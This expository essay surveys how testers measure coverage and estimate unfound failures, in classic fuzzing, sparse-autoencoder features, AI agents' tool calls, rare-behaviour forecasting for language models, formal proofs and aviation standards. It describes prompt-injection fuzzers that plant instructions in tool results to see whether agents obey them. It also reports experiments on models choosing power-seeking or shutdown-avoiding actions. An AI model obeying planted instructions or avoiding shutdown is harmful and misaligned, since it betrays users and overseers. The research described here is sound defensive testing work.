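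*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes how a language model labels each autoencoder feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. A tester could then read the label of an uncovered feature and write a test for it, which would solve one of the main problems with neuron coverage. The paper uses the features to look for subjects that benchmarks neglect and subjects on which models do badly. The features come from two public autoencoders, one with about 65,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B and one with about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B.

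*Less is Enough* (2026) explicitly defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that at least one text activates, but it uses this measure to create varied training data, not to find failures. No published experiment yet seems to show that a fuzzer finds more failures by keeping the inputs that activate new features, so nobody knows whether such coverage rises before a failure.

The share of a sparse autoencoder's features that a set of prompts activates may be a misleading measure of test coverage. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured this share as the set of prompts grew. It passed 99 per cent in several autoencoders for a model's first layer. It was lower in deeper layers, probably because some features there respond very rarely or never, so a tester could not tell an untested feature from a dead one. The percentage also depends on how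 many features the autoencoder's designers chose, because a larger number splits concepts more finely. Researchers still dispute whether the features reflect the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by comparing trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts keep their random starting values. If both did equally well on the usual measures, those measures would be poor evidence that training had found anything real.

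Even perfect features would leave the problem of combinations such as the clown's red nose. With 65,536 features, there are about 2.1 billion pairs.

### Tool calls

An AI agent's tool calls are much more like branches in code. The agent uses them to act, for example to read a file, edit it or send a message. Each call either happens or doesn't, and a program can log it without access to the model's neurons.

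Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, use the agent's sequence of tool calls as feedback. (This is not the Zhang who looked for gaps in model specifications.) They explain that ordinary branch coverage fails here because an agent may run the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. Their fuzzer tests for prompt injection. It gives the agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in the result of one of the agent's tools and records the calls that follow. If the agent carries out the planted instruction, the fuzzer saves the test as a vulnerability. If the agent doesn't, but makes a sequence of calls that no earlier test produced, the fuzzer keeps the test and mutates it further.

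This signal can rise before a failure. Suppose an agent fixing a bug normally searches the code, reads a file, edits it and runs a scan. If a planted instruction leads it to open one unrelated file and then stop, the attack has failed, but the extra call shows that the instruction had some effect. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1, the method was 33 per cent more effective at finding vulnerabilities than a version of the search without feedback. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the feedback in their own tool and found clearly fewer vulnerabilities. Most work on neuron coverage lacked this comparison.

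One complication is that an agent may make different calls when it gets the same input twice, so some new sequences are only noise. Another is that the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of calls. An agent with ten tools that makes five calls has 100,000 possible sequences. AFL ignores the overall order of jumps to avoid this kind of growth, but an agent's behaviour may be dangerous because of the order of its calls.

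*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, 2026) narrows the list by reading the agent's code. It looks for risky operations and works backwards to find chains of tools whose outputs could reach them, then generates prompts meant to make the agent follow each chain. In 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools, this raised the share of chains that the tests reached from 27 to 95 per cent. That percentage measures coverage in the older sense, because a tester can read the list of items and the maximum is known. However, the percentage counts only chains that the analysis found, and about one in twelve of those was wrong.

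The agent's developers have already written the tools, so the tester doesn't have to invent dimensions for tool calls. As an oracle, a program can often check reliably whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction, but the tester has to think of that instruction first. If an agent deletes a user's files for some other reason, it may produce a new sequence of calls, and VeriGrey would then keep the input without reporting a failure.

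*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) proposes a way to audit how much of the space of tool calls existing safety tests for agents leave uncovered. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer for the tools that agents call, handles one call at a time and leaves longer sequences to future work. Choosing useful sequences of calls from a large collection of tools is an open problem, and it gets harder when several agents pass results to one another.

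## How can a tester estimate what remains unfound?

A search that has stopped finding failures may have found them all, or it may be testing the wrong inputs. Residual risk is the chance that a failure remains at that point. A coverage criterion with a known upper bound gives testers a stopping point, but reaching it doesn't show how much risk is left. Statistical methods can estimate that risk from the test results, without a list of code paths or neurons.

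### When every test passes

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random, the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. If the failure rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95 per cent of such test runs would include a failure. A tester who sees none can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

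If an image recogniser gets 10,000 random test pictures right, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million pictures a day could still fail on up to 300 of them. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million correct answers in a row, and a person or program has to check every one.

The tests must also be drawn independently from the inputs the system will receive. Ten thousand daytime pictures put no upper limit on the failure rate at night. The rule uses only the number of tests, so an input that makes a program do something new counts the same as one that repeats familiar behaviour.

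### Behaviours seen only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a better estimate from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will never catch every species, but the rare species in the sample help estimate how many are missing. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each behaviour of the program as a species. A behaviour could be the path an input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes.

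The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has shown. If five behaviours have each turned up exactly once in a million random inputs, the chance is about 5 in a million.

This is because the million inputs could have arrived in any order, and each was equally likely to come last. The last one would have shown something new only if no other input shared its behaviour, which is true of five inputs. So the chance that the last one showed something new was 5 in a million, and the chance for the next one should be almost the same.

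A first crash would also be a new behaviour, so U is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme tried this with AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and found no crashes:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
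| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, which would have suggested that the search was nearly finished at 12 hours but going well at 24. The Good-Turing estimates correctly indicated the opposite, as AFL found only about 150 new paths between the two readings.

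After 63.6 million inputs without a crash, the 3/n rule puts the crash rate below about 5 in 100 million, a tighter limit than Good-Turing gives. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it estimates how often the search still reaches unchecked behaviour.

A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever reach. For a large number of inputs, it is approximately

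total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of paths found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, so the estimate was 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370, and AFL had found 78 per cent of them. At 24 hours, the estimated share was 98 per cent. That was too optimistic, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week, and the 24-hour count was only about 94 per cent of that.

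All these figures describe the inputs that AFL generates, not those that users or attackers send. Triggering the libwebp flaw required about 20 exact bytes, so AFL had almost no chance of generating them, but an attacker who understood the code could write them.

A tester could apply the Good-Turing estimate to a neural network, since it doesn't require code paths, but must first decide when two behaviours count as the same. When Ma and colleagues recorded the most active neuron in each layer, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations. Nearly every combination occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next photograph would produce a new one is almost 100 per cent. If the tester records only whether a chatbot answers or refuses, the estimate drops to zero after a few prompts. For agents, recording sequences of tool calls may be a sensible level of detail between these two.

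### When the search learns

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random process. AFL breaks this assumption because each discovery changes which inputs it tries next. For example, the simple fuzzer looking for "FUZZ" cannot produce "FUAA" on the next try until it has found "FAAA". After that, the chance is one in 1,024. An estimate based on the earlier inputs would not account for this increase.

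In Böhme's experiment, for example, AFL had covered 70.5 per cent of the library's statements after ten minutes, and the ecological formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7 per cent after another five. It reached 83.3 per cent. Most of the later predictions were within one percentage point of the actual figure. In a wider test on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, and Böhme concluded that they worked reasonably well despite AFL's feedback.

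Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk of a new bug in guided fuzzing, so an engineer who relied on them could stop much too early. They propose estimating the chance that the next input adds coverage, with new estimators that account for how discoveries change the search, and using that chance as an upper limit on the risk of a new bug. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe how a tester can use such estimates to decide when to stop. The tester stops when the estimated chance of finding a new bug or new coverage falls to a chosen threshold.

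### The cost of one more bug

A tester who continues may find very few additional bugs for the money. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grew exponentially, perhaps doubling with each additional bug.

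Suppose a fuzzer triggers the easiest bug once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs would then reveal about one more bug, so finding ten more would take about a thousand times as many inputs.

This also limits what an attacker gains from more machines. If a company has fuzzed its product for a day on 100 machines, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 200 may find only one more bug. But the attacker can use a different method. Language models, for example, have found flaws in code that fuzzers had tested for years.

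### Estimating from two testers

When two testers search the same program separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, explains it with frogs in a pond. Catch n₁ frogs, mark them and let them go. Later, catch n₂ frogs and count the m that have marks. The estimated number of frogs is

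N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one tester finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 40 bugs, or 30 per cent. If the second tester also found 30 per cent of all the bugs, the program has 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 bugs. Together the testers found 58, so 42 remain.

The estimate is too low if both testers favour the same easy bugs. Suppose a program really has 250 bugs, 50 easy and 200 hard, and each tester independently finds 60 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones:

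| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Found by each tester | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 20 = 125, half the true number. The testers have found 80 different bugs and would expect 45 more, but 170 remain. The large overlap among the easy bugs makes their search look more thorough than it was.

Testers who specialise in different kinds of bug cause the opposite error, because they find few of the same bugs, which makes N too high. The number of shared bugs, m, can also be uncertain. Groß found that the overlap between Fuzzilli and BigSleep was 25 or about 60 per cent, depending on how he measured it. With neural networks, it is often unclear whether two failures have the same cause, so two teams may not agree on m. Category Labs also advises caution with such estimates because the samples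 may not be independent.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that got a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. That chance gives testers a kind of evidence about unfound failures that most programs don't provide. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of prompts and use the riskiest ones to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

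Estimating a one-in-a-million chance by generating millions of answers would take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability directly, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens. This takes little computation, but it leaves out other wordings that would do just as much harm.

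Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Riskiest prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Source |
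|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 2.67 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1.78 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answers, but could forecast that one of the next 100,000 prompts will produce them fairly often.

A harmful answer can also be likely across many prompts even when no single prompt looks dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent.

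### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and repeated this for four models that are now old. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000.

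The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the riskiest ones. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a developer who relies on them may release a model that isn't safe enough.

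A smaller experiment used a more realistic measure. The researchers generated at least 100 answers to each request and counted how many contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would make it choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test set made the model favour the bad action, the forecast of that action's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may choose differently when it acts freely.

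The simulated deployments were up to a thousand times the size of the test set, while popular models answer billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend that far, but they could not check this. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the same branch of statistics to ordinary software, to estimate how much larger a difference between outputs could get if the fuzzer kept running.

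### Changes in use and users who search

These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. Suppose a company bases its forecast on a trial with office workers, then sells the model to chemistry students. The students' riskiest prompts may be unlike any the office workers wrote, so the trial data can't show how risky they are. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of prompts, not in their content. They suggest updating the forecast from live use, which would help if use changes gradually.

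Failures are harder to forecast when a user searches for them. In the experiments, no request depended on the model's earlier answers. A real attacker who gets half of an answer will reword the request and try again, as Samvelyan and colleagues' tool does. Such an attacker could find a prompt in a few hundred tries that would turn up only once in millions of independent draws, so the forecast would be far too low.

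Developers can search for such prompts themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find prompts so unusual that no user would ever send them, and can miss common ones if developers look in the wrong place. A forecast estimates what ordinary users will run into, while a search gives some idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input, including those an attacker would choose. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem turned fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz into statements that Claude then proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs,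 and within the stated limits the proofs leave no residual risk for any of them.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. No person could read that much, but a proof kernel, a small program that checks every step, makes that unnecessary. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

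The proofs apply only to programs that run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, do one thing at a time, and have a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware or code that the program loads while running. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. The companies involved believe it is the first such proof to be published.

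The proofs also have the same limits as the fuzz tests. They don't cover functions that no harness calls, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Once someone had fixed its two crashes, `unit_price` could pass such a proof and still give a price of minus 3 for a cheap item.

Stronger properties need longer specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the proof worthless, and the proof kernel would not detect it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

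Category Labs proved that a design for its blockchain would always leave users enough money to pay their fees. The code later departed from the design, and a computer on the test network crashed because a user couldn't pay. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated code reviews but found it after the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample.

### What a proof about a model would need

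The code that runs a neural network can be proved never to crash, like any other program, but the proof would hold whatever the weights were, so a tester would learn nothing from it about the network's answers. A proof about the answers must precisely specify the inputs it covers, the property the outputs must have, and the calculation that turns the inputs into outputs, including how the hardware rounds numbers.

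For image recognisers, researchers can specify one useful property. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to picture x, they can try to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

A proof that a network gives the same label to every image within a set distance of one picture rules out adversarial examples in that range. But it doesn't cover images outside the range, and the shared label could be wrong. Proving that the network recognises every cyclist would require a pixel-level definition of a cyclist, which nobody can write.

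The same difficulty arises in proving that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, because somebody would have to define "dangerous" for every possible text, including translations, hints and answers that are harmful only in combination. If another model is used as the definition, any mistakes in that model also affect the proof.

Properties of an agent's actions are easier to specify. "The agent never deletes a file outside its project folder" is precise, and engineers can enforce it with ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs. They can then prove that the checking code works for every possible model output, without proving anything about the model itself. The agent could still ruin files inside the folder, because the property doesn't cover them.

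### What aviation authorities require

Aviation authorities faced the problem of residual risk long before neural networks. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The authorities therefore ask developers for evidence of how carefully they built and checked the software, rather than for a measured failure rate.

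DO-178C is the accepted guidance for conventional software. For the most critical software, it requires the tests to achieve MC/DC, the rule about individual conditions that Sun and colleagues adapted for neural networks. Developers must derive the tests from the written requirements, not from the code, and then measure coverage. If the tests didn't exercise some of the code, that points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Used this way, coverage is a check on the requirements and tests, not an estimate of the remaining risk.

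A neural network's code has few decisions for tests to cover, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a different kind of evidence, which it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance for machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as altitude, light and weather, and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. They must keep the test data separate from the training data, check that small changes to an input don't greatly change the output, and give numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform in use than in testing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into formal specifications.

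The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for the same purpose, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It too focuses on the development process, including how developers choose and check their data, and initially covers models that stop learning before they enter service.

The 3/n rule and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues also depend on representative data. Engineers can come fairly close to collecting such data for a camera system that finds runways, because they can list the airports and weather conditions in which a plane may land, and nobody is altering the runways to fool the system. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list the situations it will face in this way, and users may reword their prompts to fool it.
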